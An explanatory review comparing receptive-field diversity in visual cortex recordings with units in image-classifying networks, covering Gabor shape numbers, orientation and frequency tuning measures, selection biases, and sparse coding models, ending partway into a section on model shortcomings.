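# Receptive-field diversity in artificial vision networks and in visual cortex

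## Receptive fields, tuning and the meaning of diversity

The visual cortex is the region at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. Each of its neurons responds to some patterns and not to others. One fires in response to a vertical edge at a particular place in view, another to a patch of fine texture, and some at later stages of processing to shapes as complex as a face. A neuron's receptive field is the region of the image that affects it, together with the pattern within that region that drives its response. In primates, the pathway for recognising objects runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT).

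Artificial neural networks that learn to classify images also consist of many small units, each responding to its own pattern, and many units in the early layers resemble V1 neurons. But V1 neurons vary a great deal in what they respond to and how selective they are, so a network could reproduce the textbook neuron perfectly and still lack most of that variety. Comparing the variety in the two systems requires some vocabulary, most of which physiologists developed between the 1950s and the early 2000s.

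### Mapping a receptive field

The physiologist Keffer Hartline applied the idea of a receptive field to cells in the retina in 1938. Two decades later, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel extended it to the cortex in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959). Recording from single cells in anaesthetised cats, they shone small spots of light on the retina and marked each place as excitatory, or "on", if a spot there made the cell fire faster, and as inhibitory, or "off", if it silenced the cell or set off a burst when the light went out. They studied 45 cells thoroughly, spending two to nine hours on each.

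Retinal cells have round fields with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory ring, or the reverse, whereas the cortical fields had long, narrow regions lying side by side. One cortical cell fired weakly to a spot one degree across in the middle of its field and not at all to a spot that covered the whole field. A vertical slit of light, one degree by eight, drove it strongly, but the same slit turned horizontal had no effect. The map of the field explains these responses. A vertical slit fills the excitatory strip and misses the inhibitory flanks, while a horizontal one covers a little of the strip and a lot of the flanks, so the two effects cancel. This preference for one orientation is called orientation selectivity. Its discovery was partly luck. Ringach (2004) recounts in *Mapping receptive fields in primary visual cortex* that Hubel and Wiesel noticed a cell firing to the moving shadow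 from the edge of a glass slide as they pushed the slide into their instrument.

Later physiologists replaced the hand-held spot with reverse correlation. The experimenter shows a fast random sequence of images and averages those that were on the screen a fixed interval, some tens of milliseconds, before each spike. In the average, points that affect the cell's firing stand out as bright or dark against grey. Erich Sutter did this in 1975 with two tape recorders, an oscilloscope and a camera with its shutter left open to average the images on film.

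The average estimates the weights w in the linear–nonlinear model, where firing rate = g(w · x). Here x is the image, w · x is the sum of its pixel values multiplied by their weights, and g is a fixed function that cuts off negative values, because a cell cannot fire a negative number of spikes. Ringach stresses that the cell's tuning depends on g as well as w, because a threshold removes weak responses and so makes the cell look more selective than its weights alone would. A unit in the first layer of an image network has the same form, but its weights can be read directly.

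### The Gabor function and its shape numbers

The standard description of these maps in V1 is the Gabor function, a sine wave under a bell-shaped envelope. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, fitted it to macaque neurons in this form:

h(x′, y′) = A · exp(−x′²/2σ_x² − y′²/2σ_y²) · cos(2πf x′ + φ)

The coordinates x′ and y′ are obtained by shifting the origin to the field's centre (x₀, y₀) and rotating the axes by the field's orientation θ, so that x′ runs across the stripes and y′ along them. A is the amplitude, σ_x and σ_y are the widths of the envelope along x′ and y′, and f is the spatial frequency of the wave (light–dark cycles per degree of visual angle). The phase φ sets where the stripes sit under the envelope. The field is symmetric when φ = 0, with a bar flanked on both sides by regions of opposite sign, and antisymmetric when φ =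 π/2, with light next to dark, as at an edge.

That makes eight parameters, and most of them say nothing about shape. Ringach therefore reduced the envelope to two dimensionless numbers:

n_x = σ_x f  and  n_y = σ_y f

The numbers n_x and n_y give the width and length of the envelope in units of the wave's period. They don't change when the field is moved, rotated, enlarged or shifted in phase. Enlarging the field has no effect because the envelope's size σ grows by the same factor by which the wave's frequency f shrinks. If both numbers are near zero, the field is a round blob. A large n_x means many stripes, and a large n_y means long stripes.

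n_x and n_y also determine how selective the filter is. Frequency tuning is finer when the field has more stripes (larger n_x), and orientation tuning is finer when the stripes are longer (larger n_y). In the spatial-frequency domain, a Gabor function is a Gaussian centred on f, with a standard deviation of roughly f/(2πn_x) along the frequency axis and 1/(2πn_y) radians in orientation. A field with n_x = n_y = 0.5 thus has a spread of about 32% in frequency and 18° in orientation, before any threshold sharpens it.

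### Tuning curves

A tuning curve plots a cell's response against one property of the stimulus while the others stay fixed. The usual stimulus is a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. Rotating the grating gives the orientation tuning curve, and changing the width of its stripes gives the spatial frequency tuning curve. Each curve has a width and a peak, which marks the cell's preferred orientation or spatial frequency.

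For the selectivity of a whole orientation curve, Ringach, Shapley and Hawken, in *Orientation Selectivity in Macaque V1* (2002), used circular variance:

V = 1 − | Σ r_k e^{i2θ_k} | / Σ r_k

Here r_k is the response to a grating at orientation θ_k. Each response can be drawn as an arrow of length r_k at angle 2θ_k, with the angle doubled because a grating rotated by 180° is the same grating. If the arrows are laid end to end, V is 1 minus the ratio of the distance between the chain's two ends to the total length of the arrows. V is 1 if the cell responds equally to every orientation, because the chain ends where it started, and 0 if the cell responds to only one orientation, because the chain is straight.

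Three invented cells, tested every 30°, show how the number behaves. Responses are in spikes per second.

| Angle from preferred orientation | Sharp | Broad | Sharp on a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 20 | 12 | 25 |
| 30° either side | 5 and 5 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| 60° either side | 0 and 0 | 8 and 8 | 5 and 5 |
| 90° | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Total length of arrows | 30 | 54 | 60 |
| Distance from start to end | 25 | 8 | 25 |
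| Circular variance V | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Half-width at 71% of peak | 12° | 53° | 15° |
| V after subtracting the lowest response | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.17 |

For the sharp cell the sum is 20 + 5 cos 60° + 5 cos 60° = 25, and V = 1 − 25/30. The third cell is the sharp one with five extra spikes per second at every orientation. The extra spikes cancel in the numerator but increase the denominator, so V rises from 0.17 to 0.58, while the half-width, the other common measure of sharpness, barely changes. Ringach and his co-authors found real pairs of neurons that differ in this way, with nearly identical peaks but quite different responses far from the peak. Describing a cell as "sharply tuned" is therefore incomplete without naming the measure.

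The last row matters when comparing networks with brains. Ringach and colleagues deliberately left each cell's baseline firing in the calculation. Network activations can be negative, which breaks the formula, so *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026), a study of orientation selectivity in vision transformers, subtracts the lowest point of each curve before computing its selectivity index, 1 − V. The subtraction is a reasonable fix, but it removes the plateau and makes the third cell indistinguishable from the first. Network and monkey values may therefore not be comparable, even though both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

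Cells also differ in how much their responses depend on the position of a stimulus. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), Hubel and Wiesel divided cortical cells into simple and complex. A simple cell has separate on and off regions, so its response depends on exactly where the light and dark bars fall. A complex cell responds to a bar of the right orientation almost anywhere in its field. Drifting a grating across the field provides a way to measure this difference. A simple cell fires a burst for each stripe that passes, whereas a complex cell raises its firing rate and holds it there. F1 is the size of the part of the response that rises and falls with the passing stripes, and F0 is the mean response. Cells with an F1/F0 ratio above 1 are classed as simple.

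De Valois, Albrecht and Thorell (1982), in *Spatial Frequency Selectivity of Cells in Macaque Visual Cortex*, calculated the expected response of an ideal simple cell with no resting activity. The response is the upper half of a sine wave, with a mean of 1/π of the peak and an F1 of 1/2 of the peak, so the ratio of F1 to the mean is π/2, or 1.57. They subtracted resting activity before computing the ratio, which removes its upper limit. Without the subtraction, the ratio cannot exceed 2, because firing rates are never negative.

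Surround suppression is the drop in a cell's response when the stimulus extends beyond its receptive field. To measure it, the experimenter enlarges a circular grating step by step. The response grows until the grating fills the field, and in many cells it then falls, even though light in the surround alone would not make the cell fire. A common index divides the size of the fall by the peak response, so 0 means no suppression and 1 means complete suppression. The linear–nonlinear model does not easily explain this or several related effects. The usual remedy, described in Ringach's 2004 review, is to divide the filter's output by the summed activity of a pool of other cells. A stimulus in the surround increases the divisor but not the filter's output, so the response falls. A convolutional network without such division has to produce suppression some other way, for instance with negative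 weights in later layers.

### What counts as a unit in a network

Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, observe that physiologists use "receptive field" both for the region where stimuli make a neuron fire and for the stimulus it responds to most, and that researchers apply both meanings to artificial networks. In a convolutional network the region is easy to work out. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the output of the layer below, and each filter's responses form a map called a channel. The image region that affects one point in a channel grows from layer to layer.

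A convolutional filter has the same weights at every position, so all points in a channel share one preferred pattern, and researchers usually treat the whole channel as one unit. Diversity in a convolutional layer therefore has to come from the number of channels. A first layer with 64 channels holds 64 patterns however many positions it covers. Cortex does not share weights across positions, so two V1 neurons at neighbouring positions can differ in every respect.

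Receptive fields are harder to define in vision transformers. The model cuts the image into square patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of blocks. Within each block, information passes between tokens across the whole image, and then a small network, the MLP, processes each token separately. Each block adds its result to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. Any patch can influence any other from the first block on, so the region part of a receptive field is much less meaningful.

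Mohan and colleagues list three candidates for the unit. The first is a single coordinate of the residual stream, but no coordinate is special, because the network would compute exactly the same thing if one rotated all the coordinates and adjusted the weights to match. The second, an MLP neuron, is a safer choice because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which fixes the axes. The third is a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a small added network that rebuilds the layer's activity from a large learned set of features, using only a few at a time. The number of units with orientation tuning can depend on which candidate is chosen.

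### Four senses of diversity

Hubel and Wiesel opened their 1962 paper by remarking on the great diversity of cell types in the cortex. People who compare networks with brains use "diversity" in at least four senses, and a network can match cortex in one sense but not in another.

The most familiar kind of diversity is the range of preferences, meaning the orientations, spatial frequencies and image positions that the population covers. A hundred sharply tuned cells whose preferred orientations are spread evenly over all angles are fully diverse in orientation by this measure.

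The same hundred cells have no diversity in sharpness and shape. Diversity in this sense is the spread of V, half-width, n_x and n_y, and suppression. An average does not measure this spread, since a hundred copies of the median neuron would match the median exactly and have no spread.

Combinations describe which properties occur together in the same cell. De Valois and colleagues found that cells with narrow orientation tuning tend to have narrow spatial frequency tuning too. *Correlation of local and global orientation and spatial frequency tuning* (Xing, Ringach and colleagues, 2004) re-examined this link using a measure of frequency selectivity modelled on circular variance. The separate distributions of the two properties would not reveal such a link.

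The most demanding sense of diversity is that a population contains distinct types, meaning that its members fall into clusters with few cells in between. It is also the easiest sense to claim too soon. De Valois and colleagues complained that physiologists kept naming classes from a few examples, when examples from the two ends of a continuum will always look different. Even a distribution with two peaks may not show that there are distinct types. The distribution of F1/F0 in V1 has two peaks, but Ringach and colleagues point to modelling work in which the same shape arises from cells whose underlying properties form a single group.

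Combinations of tuning properties need their own test, as a hypothetical population of 100 cells can show. Each cell has either sharp or broad orientation tuning and either narrow or wide frequency tuning.

| Number of cells | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp orientation, narrow frequency | 50 | 25 |
| Sharp orientation, wide frequency | 0 | 25 |
| Broad orientation, narrow frequency | 0 | 25 |
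| Broad orientation, wide frequency | 50 | 25 |
| All cells with sharp orientation tuning | 50 | 50 |
| All cells with narrow frequency tuning | 50 | 50 |

Each property has the same distribution in A and B, but the correlation between the two properties is 1 in A and 0 in B. B therefore contains two kinds of cell that A lacks, sharp and wide cells and broad and narrow cells. In Gabor terms, a sharp and wide cell has a large n_y and a small n_x, which makes it a detector of single long bars, while a broad and narrow cell has a receptive field of many short stripes. If A were the cortex and B the network, half of the network's units would have no counterpart in the cortex, yet a score that compared each property's histogram separately would still be perfect.

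The problem grows quickly with the number of properties. Ten properties with two values each allow 1,024 combinations, while ten matching histograms fix only ten numbers. Ringach and colleagues had 308 neurons, a large sample for this kind of recording, but even that many would leave at least 716 combinations empty. Such comparisons therefore tend to stop at pairs of properties.

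## What recordings from visual cortex show

Among pairs of tuning properties, n_x and n_y, the width and length of a receptive field in cycles, best describe its shape. Ringach published measurements of the pair from 70 macaque cells as a benchmark for theories of the simple cell.

### The shapes of simple cells

He used F1/F0 to identify simple cells in anaesthetised, paralysed monkeys, and mapped the cells' receptive fields by showing the monkeys gratings and applying reverse correlation. Any small image is a weighted sum of gratings that differ in orientation, spatial frequency and phase, so the average effect of each grating on a cell's firing gives that grating's weight in the receptive field. Adding up the weighted gratings produces the map.

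Small eye movements can spoil such a map. A typical cell near the centre of gaze prefers about 4 cycles per degree, so one light–dark cycle spans 15 minutes of arc, and a drift of 2 minutes shifts the pattern by 48° of phase. Eyes sometimes drift even under a paralysing drug. Ringach discarded 37 of his 107 measurements because the responses suggested that the eye had moved. He also left out a minority of cells, mostly selective for direction of motion, whose phase moved steadily during the response. The remaining maps are clean, but they include no fields that shift over time.

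Gabor functions fitted the 70 maps well. In a plot of n_y against n_x, the cells lie close to a single curve that runs from round blobs near the origin to fields with several long stripes. Fields with more stripes usually have longer ones too. Half the cells lie within 0.43 of the origin, so blobs and stubby fields are common.

The phases fell into two clusters, one near symmetric fields and one near antisymmetric ones (P < 0.02 on a test for more than one peak). Blob-like cells tended to be symmetric, as a true blob has to be, and sharply tuned cells tended to be antisymmetric. Earlier studies in cats had found phases spread evenly. Ringach suggests several reasons for the difference: most of the cat studies reduced the field to one dimension first, which makes phase estimates noisier, and they may not have checked for eye movements as strictly. Cats and monkeys may also differ. The field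 shapes agree much better across the two species. Cat fields that Jones and Palmer mapped with small spots fall in nearly the same part of the plot, with slightly fewer stripes.

Seventy cells are weak support for a claim about the full range of shapes. Lindeberg (2024), in *Do the receptive fields in the primary visual cortex span a variability*, notes that public data with complete receptive-field maps are scarce and that there are no firm measurements of how much elongation varies. He argues indirectly that it does vary. In his mathematical model of V1 cells, more elongated fields have sharper orientation tuning, and recordings show that sharpness varies widely, so elongation should vary too. This inference holds only if elongation is what sharpens the tuning, but thresholds and inhibition can also sharpen it.

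### Orientation selectivity in every layer

The sample for sharpness is larger. Ringach and colleagues recorded their 308 V1 neurons, simple and complex, in 26 anaesthetised macaques. They determined which of the six cortical layers each cell lay in by burning small marks along the electrode's track and later locating them in slices of the tissue.

Circular variance was distributed almost evenly from 0 to 1, with a median of 0.61. By this measure, the median V1 neuron is about as selective as the invented cell with a sharp peak on a plateau in the previous section's table, which scored 0.58. Half-widths were less evenly spread, with a median of 23.5° and a tail of broader cells. Cells with half-widths below 40° had circular variances anywhere from 0 to 0.8, so each measure only loosely constrains the other.

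Resting activity explains some of the spread in circular variance, but not most of it. Circular variance differs widely even among cells that never fire without a stimulus. The response to a grating at right angles to the preferred orientation, which would be zero in a textbook cell, matters more. In 62 V1 cells, both that response and the resting rate were zero. Among the other 246, the right-angled grating lowered firing below the resting rate in 146 and raised it above that rate in 100.

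Cells without orientation preference were once thought to lie in layer 4C, where signals from the eyes arrive, and in small patches of layers 2 and 3. Ringach and his co-authors found weakly tuned cells in every layer, and in each one at least a quarter of the cells had a circular variance above 0.65. Layers 3B, 4C and 5 seemed to have more of them, but the differences between layers were not significant. *Laminar Subnetworks of Response Suppression in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* reports more recent recordings with one significant difference. The response to a grating at right angles to the preferred one is larger, relative to the preferred response, in the lower part of layer 4C than in any other layer. The upper part of 4C differs only from the lower part.

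### Spatial frequency

De Valois and colleagues measured spatial frequency tuning in 358 macaque cells, 228 with receptive fields within 1.5° of the centre of gaze and 130 with fields 3° to 5° away. For each frequency, they found the contrast a grating needed to produce a fixed response. They defined bandwidth as the distance, in octaves (doublings of frequency), between the two frequencies where sensitivity fell to half its peak.

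The median bandwidth was 1.4 octaves for simple cells and 1.5 for complex cells. Most cells had bandwidths between 1 and 1.5 octaves, but some were below 1 and a sizeable group reached about 2. The paper questioned whether it makes sense to speak of a single bandwidth for the visual system. Preferred frequencies varied even more, from 0.5 to 15 cycles per degree among cells with receptive fields at the centre of gaze, with no sign of the three or four separate channels that one theory had proposed.

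The Gabor model provides a rough check of this sample against Ringach's. For a linear Gabor filter, sensitivity falls to half its peak at about f(1 ± 0.187/n_x), so the bandwidth is

log₂[(1 + 0.187/n_x) / (1 − 0.187/n_x)] octaves.

At n_x = 0.43 this gives a bandwidth of 1.35 octaves. At least half of Ringach's cells have a lower n_x and so should have wider bandwidths, which agrees with the median of 1.4 octaves that De Valois and colleagues found for simple cells. Below n_x = 0.19 the response no longer falls to half its peak on the low-frequency side, so the filter responds to all low frequencies, as the blob-like cells do.

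Recordings also partly show how these properties combine. Cells that preferred spatial frequencies above 5 cycles per degree had a median bandwidth of 1.2 octaves, compared with 1.7 octaves for cells that preferred frequencies below 2 cycles per degree. Orientation bandwidth and frequency bandwidth had a correlation of 0.5 across the 168 cells with both measurements, which puts real V1 about halfway between the two invented populations of the previous section.

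### Cells that prefer corners, curves and crossings

All of these distributions were measured with gratings, which contain no corners. In *Complex Pattern Selectivity in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed two awake macaques a much wider set of stimuli. They used two-photon calcium imaging, in which neurons carry a protein that glows more brightly when the cell fires, so a microscope can follow hundreds of cells at once. The cells lay in a thin sheet 160 to 180 micrometres below the surface.

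Tang and colleagues made 9,500 images by rotating 138 basic patterns in steps of 22.5° and showing them at five positions. Of these, 1,600 were edges, bars and gratings, and 7,900 were curves, corners, crosses and composites such as rings and rays. One monkey saw all the images over several days, and the other saw 4,605. The researchers called a cell curvature-selective if every image that drove it above half its maximum response was a curve or contained one, and they defined corner-selective cells in the same way.

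| | Monkey A | Monkey B |
|---|---|---|
| Cells analysed | 767 | 816 |
| Curvature-selective | 57 (7%) | 53 (6%) |
| Corner-selective | 77 (10%) | 93 (11%) |
| Best curve ÷ best bar, edge or grating, curvature cells | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Best corner ÷ best bar, edge or grating, corner cells | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The curvature cells that Tang and colleagues recorded responded at least twice as strongly to the best curve as to any of the bars, including short ones. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the cells were end-stopped, meaning that they respond well to a short bar and poorly to a long one. An end-stopped cell also responds to curves, because only a short piece of a curve lies along its preferred orientation, but it should respond about as strongly to a short bar.

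The direction of the ratios is more certain than their size. Fluorescence is not proportional to firing rate, so a ratio of 4.3 in fluorescence may not be 4.3 in spikes. The bars also came in only a few lengths and two widths, so the experiment would have underestimated how strongly a cell responds to bars if it preferred a size in between. *A Large Dataset of Macaque V1 Responses to Natural Images*, a conference abstract, raises the broader concern that the artificial shapes themselves may have biased the result. It describes a follow-up with 1,689 V1 neurons from three macaques and 30,000 to 50,000 natural images.

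Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found another group in the upper layers of macaque V1, made up of many cells that lack orientation tuning but respond strongly to plaids, which are two gratings laid across each other. A plaid cell has a circular variance close to 1, yet it may be quite selective. Some of the cells at the unselective end of the flat 2002 histogram could therefore be selective for stimuli that were not tested.

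### Preferred images and suppressing images

Any fixed set of stimuli has this problem, so physiologists have started to use models to search for the stimulus. They record a neuron's responses to thousands of photographs, train a neural network to predict them, and then adjust the pixels of a noise image step by step until the predicted response is as high as possible. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* applied this method to V1 cells of anaesthetised monkeys, with several target firing rates for each cell. In an "inception loop", experimenters also show the synthesised image to the same neuron to test whether it fires.

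*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes such a loop in awake mice, with 5,100 photographs and thousands of excitatory neurons in layers 2 and 3. The study measured invariance, meaning how much an image can change while the cell keeps responding. Neurons in these layers were more invariant than the neurons that send them signals. Cells also differ in invariance, which neither a Gabor fit nor a single preferred image captures.

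These findings are compatible with the Gabor description of a cell's linear part. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, mouse V1 cells with reliable responses had Gabor-like linear receptive fields, similar to those in monkeys. A linear receptive field is the best linear approximation to a cell's responses, so a cell with a Gabor-like one can still respond most strongly to an image that looks nothing like it.

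Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, searched for both the image that drives a cell most and the one that drives it least. They recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, from two macaques per area, while the monkeys looked at natural images. For each area, they trained a network to predict the neurons' responses, kept the neurons it predicted well, and ran 1.2 million photographs through it.

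They summarised each cell by the skewness of its responses across all the photographs. A highly skewed cell is nearly silent for most images and fires strongly to a few, like the textbook feature detector. A cell with low skewness responds in a graded way and usually has a higher resting rate, so its firing can go down as well as up. Skewness varied continuously across cells, and the cutoff of 2.0 was chosen for convenience. In V1, 315 of 443 cells fell below the cutoff, as did 168 of 205 in V4.

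In these graded V1 cells, the preferred images were edges and gratings, as expected. The least-driving images also had a consistent structure. They differed from the preferred images in orientation, though not always by a right angle, and in spatial frequency, phase or texture. Karantzas and colleagues ran the same search on simulated textbook simple and complex cells, and neither model explains the real cells. The simulated simple cell's least-driving image was its preferred grating at a shifted phase, and the simulated complex cell had no coherent least-driving image.

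The experimenters tested for suppression using photographs the monkeys had seen, 75 for V1 and 150 for V4, and did not show them the synthesised worst images. For each cell, they checked the photograph that the model ranked lowest. In graded cells, recorded firing to that photograph was below the resting rate. Independently trained models also agreed on which images were worst. Differences in effective contrast may still account for some of the suppression, because the matching method equalises only one measure of it. The best and worst images also describe a cell only partly. In V4, an image's similarity to them explained 23% of the variation in the model's predicted responses for graded cells, compared with 4% when random images replaced them.

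Two cells with the same preferred image can have different suppressing images, because a cell's suppressing image is not simply the opposite of its preferred one. Comparing preferred images alone would therefore miss some of the diversity among cells. Within an area, the images that excite one cell often suppress another, and this holds across monkeys. Karantzas and colleagues found the same arrangement in V1 and two neighbouring visual areas of the mouse. An early version was already visible in 2002, in the 146 cells that a right-angled grating suppressed below their resting rate.

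### V4

Preferences are harder to quantify in V4, because no function describes its cells the way the Gabor describes those in V1. Many V4 cells are selective for pieces of outline such as curves and corners. *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* used two-photon imaging in awake macaques and reports that these cells cluster in patches, and that curve cells and corner cells differ mainly in how smooth a contour they prefer. Karantzas and colleagues obtained a wider range of preferred images, with curved contours, textured surfaces, particular colour combinations, branching structures and shapes like eyes. The images that suppressed the cells were just as elaborate. But the model predicted only 52% of the V4 cells well enough to keep, against 98% in V1, and Karantzas and colleagues think the greater complexity of V4 tuning is part of the reason. The published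 V4 images may therefore underrepresent the most complicated cells.

### Types or a continuum

Whether this variety falls into distinct types is still partly open. De Valois and colleagues took the two peaks in their F1/F0 distribution as proof of two cell types, but later modelling has weakened that inference. In macaque V1, the distribution of phase has two peaks, while those of preferred frequency, circular variance and skewness do not.

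Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, devised a more direct test. A network trained to predict the responses of many neurons learns a separate list of weights for each one, which summarises what that neuron does. The researchers added a penalty during training that pulls these lists towards a chosen number of centres. They trained the model from three different random starts and measured how consistently it grouped the same neurons together, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If a population has 20 types, agreement should peak at 20 groups.

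They first tried the method on ganglion cells, the output cells of the retina, which have well-established types. In marmosets, agreement reached 0.96 and the groups matched the known types, including one with only five cells. In mouse V1, agreement roughly doubled compared with ordinary clustering, so the summaries have some local structure, but no number of groups from 5 to 60 stood out. A stronger pull towards the centres during training produced neat islands in the plots by erasing real differences between cells, and it made the model worse at predicting the neurons.

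That is good evidence for a continuum among excitatory cells in mouse V1, at least in their responses to grey-scale photographs. The cells could still fall into types by their genes or wiring. No one has run an equivalent test in macaque V1. The piecemeal evidence there suggests that most properties vary gradually, but whether simple and complex cells are separate types is unresolved. The patches in V4 do not settle the matter either, since neighbouring cells with similar preferences can still be points on a continuum.

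### How species, stimuli and selection change the measured spread

About half the neurons in mouse V1 respond to gratings in two-photon studies, whereas nearly all do in cats and primates. O'Herron, Levy and colleagues (2020) traced much of this gap to cortical depth in *An Unexpected Dependence of Cortical Depth in Shaping Neural Responsiveness and Selectivity*. From layer 2 to layer 4 of mouse V1, the share of responsive neurons nearly doubled, reaching the level of other species, while orientation selectivity fell. Imaging favours the upper layers, so some of the apparent difference between mice and monkeys comes from which layers were recorded.

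The choice of electrode can also affect which cells are recorded. De Valois and colleagues classed 61% of their cells as simple, whereas Hubel and Wiesel had reported 12% in macaques in 1968, counting only simple and complex cells. De Valois and colleagues suggested a few explanations, including that their finer electrodes picked up small cells more easily and that they recorded closer to the centre of gaze. Position in the visual field has a clearer effect on preferred frequency. Cells further from the centre prefer lower frequencies, so a sample that pools positions will look more diverse than one from a single patch of cortex.

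Photographs can drive cells that simpler stimuli do not. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports that V1 neurons often respond more to particular photographs than would be expected of contour detectors, for reasons that are not obvious from looking at the images.

Finally, every study has rules for which cells to keep, and these differ even among studies that used gratings in macaque V1. For example, *Comparison of orientation encoding across layers within single columns of primate V1* uses a lower firing threshold than Ringach and colleagues did.

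| Recording | Cells kept | Main rule for keeping a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Ringach, macaque V1 | 70 of 107 | simple, with no sign of eye movement |
| Ringach and colleagues, macaque V1 | 308 | at least 5 spikes/s above a threshold set from resting activity |
| De Valois and colleagues, macaque V1 | 358 for frequency, 222 for orientation | the electrode held the cell long enough for the test |
| *Comparison of orientation encoding across layers*, macaque V1 | 661 | at least 3 spikes/s to the best grating |
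| Tang and colleagues, macaque V1 | 1,583 of 2,121 | strong enough peak signal to any of the stimuli |
| Karantzas and colleagues, macaque V1 | 443 of 453 | the model predicts the cell well |
| Karantzas and colleagues, macaque V4 | 205 of 394 | the model predicts the cell well |
| *A simplified minimodel*, mouse V1 | 14,504 of 29,608 | reliable responses to repeated images |

The selection rules can exclude the cells that make a population diverse. A hypothetical curvature cell might fire 16 spikes per second to its best curve and 4 to its best grating. Tang and colleagues would probably have kept it, but it would have fallen below the 2002 threshold and been left out of the distribution of orientation selectivity. The flat histogram of 308 cells therefore describes V1 neurons that respond well to gratings. Comparing network units with that histogram requires applying a similar threshold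 to the units first.

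## Models that learn receptive fields from natural images

Recordings show how V1 cells vary, but not why so many of them prefer edges and stripes. One family of theories attributes this preference to the images that animals see. A theorist trains a model on many thousands of patches cut from photographs, using a general rule that includes nothing about edges or orientation, and compares the receptive fields that form with those of real cells.

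### The sparse coding objective

A weighted sum of fixed patterns can reproduce a small image:

I(x, y) = Σ_i a_i φ_i(x, y)

I(x, y) is the brightness at each point. The patterns φ_i, called basis functions, are the same for every image, while the coefficients a_i vary. Many different sets of basis functions could represent the images, so a theory needs a criterion for choosing among them.

Principal component analysis finds mutually orthogonal patterns that capture as much of the variance as possible. On photographs, these patterns spread across the whole patch, and most look like no known cortical receptive field. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field attributed this failure to the method's reliance on correlations between pairs of pixels. An edge depends on the alignment of many pixels at once. Scrambling the phases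 of an image destroys its edges but keeps the pairwise correlations, and the components of such images looked identical to those of real photographs.

Olshausen and Field conjectured that any one natural image needs only a few patterns out of a large set. To find that set, they minimised

E = Σ_x,y [I(x, y) − Σ_i a_i φ_i(x, y)]² + λ Σ_i S(a_i/σ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the image and the weighted sum. Without it, minimizing the objective would set every coefficient to zero. The second term is a penalty on activity. S grows with the size of a coefficient, σ sets the scale of that growth, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Olshausen and Field tried log(1 + x²), |x| and −exp(−x²) for S, with similar results.

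All three functions penalize concentrated activity less than spread-out activity. Suppose two units have coefficients of 3 and 4 in one code and 5 and 0 in another, with σ = 1. The squares add up to 25 in both cases. With log(1 + x²), the total penalty is 5.1 for the spread-out code and 3.3 for the concentrated one. With |x|, the penalties are 7 and 5. Sparse autoencoders descend from this objective.

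### One learning step

Learning alternates between two stages. In the first, the basis functions stay fixed and the coefficients for one image settle according to

da_i/dt = b_i − Σ_j C_ij a_j − (λ/σ) S′(a_i/σ)

Here b_i measures how well the image matches basis function i, and is computed by multiplying the two pixel by pixel and adding up the products. C_ij is the same sum for two basis functions, so it measures their overlap. Units with overlapping functions therefore inhibit each other. The last term pushes every coefficient towards zero.

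In the second stage the basis functions change a little, with the coefficients held fixed:

Δφ_i(x, y) = η ⟨ a_i [I(x, y) − Î(x, y)] ⟩

Î is the reconstructed image, η is a small learning rate, and the angle brackets denote an average over a batch of images. Each function moves towards the part of the image that the code failed to reproduce, in proportion to how active the function was.

A toy case with three basis functions and a two-pixel image, with values (4, 4), shows both stages. S is |x|, and λ and σ are chosen so that the last term subtracts 2 from an active unit and keeps a unit silent if its net input is below 2.

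| Basis function | Match with image | Inhibition from the third unit | Net input | Final coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0.8 × 3.6 = 2.88 | 1.12 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 0.6 × 3.6 = 2.16 | 1.84 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 5.6 | none | 5.6 | 3.6 |

The first two units match the image fairly well, but the third matches it better and silences them. The reconstruction is 3.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.88, 2.16), which leaves an error of (1.12, 1.84). With η = 0.01, the third function becomes (0.84, 0.67), or (0.78, 0.62) after rescaling to its old length. Its direction is now closer to that of the image, (0.71, 0.71). The other two functions don't change, because their coefficients were zero.

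Olshausen and Field repeated this with 192 basis functions and about 400,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs. They first whitened the photographs by filtering them to even out the variance across spatial frequencies, so that coarse changes in brightness wouldn't dominate the error. Nearly all the functions became localised, oriented and tuned to a band of spatial frequencies. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 in real simple cells, and they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times in real cells.

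Olshausen and Field called these values reasonably similar to those of simple cells, but the difference in bandwidth means that the typical learned field had more stripes than the typical cell's. By the Gabor formula in the previous section, the learned fields' bandwidth of 1.1 octaves corresponds to an n_x of about 0.51, and the cells' 1.5 octaves to about 0.39.

### What the first models missed

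Ringach found the same mismatch when he compared his macaque cells with a later version of sparse coding and with independent component analysis. The latter is a method for finding statistically independent coefficients, normally with as many basis functions as input dimensions and no reconstruction error.

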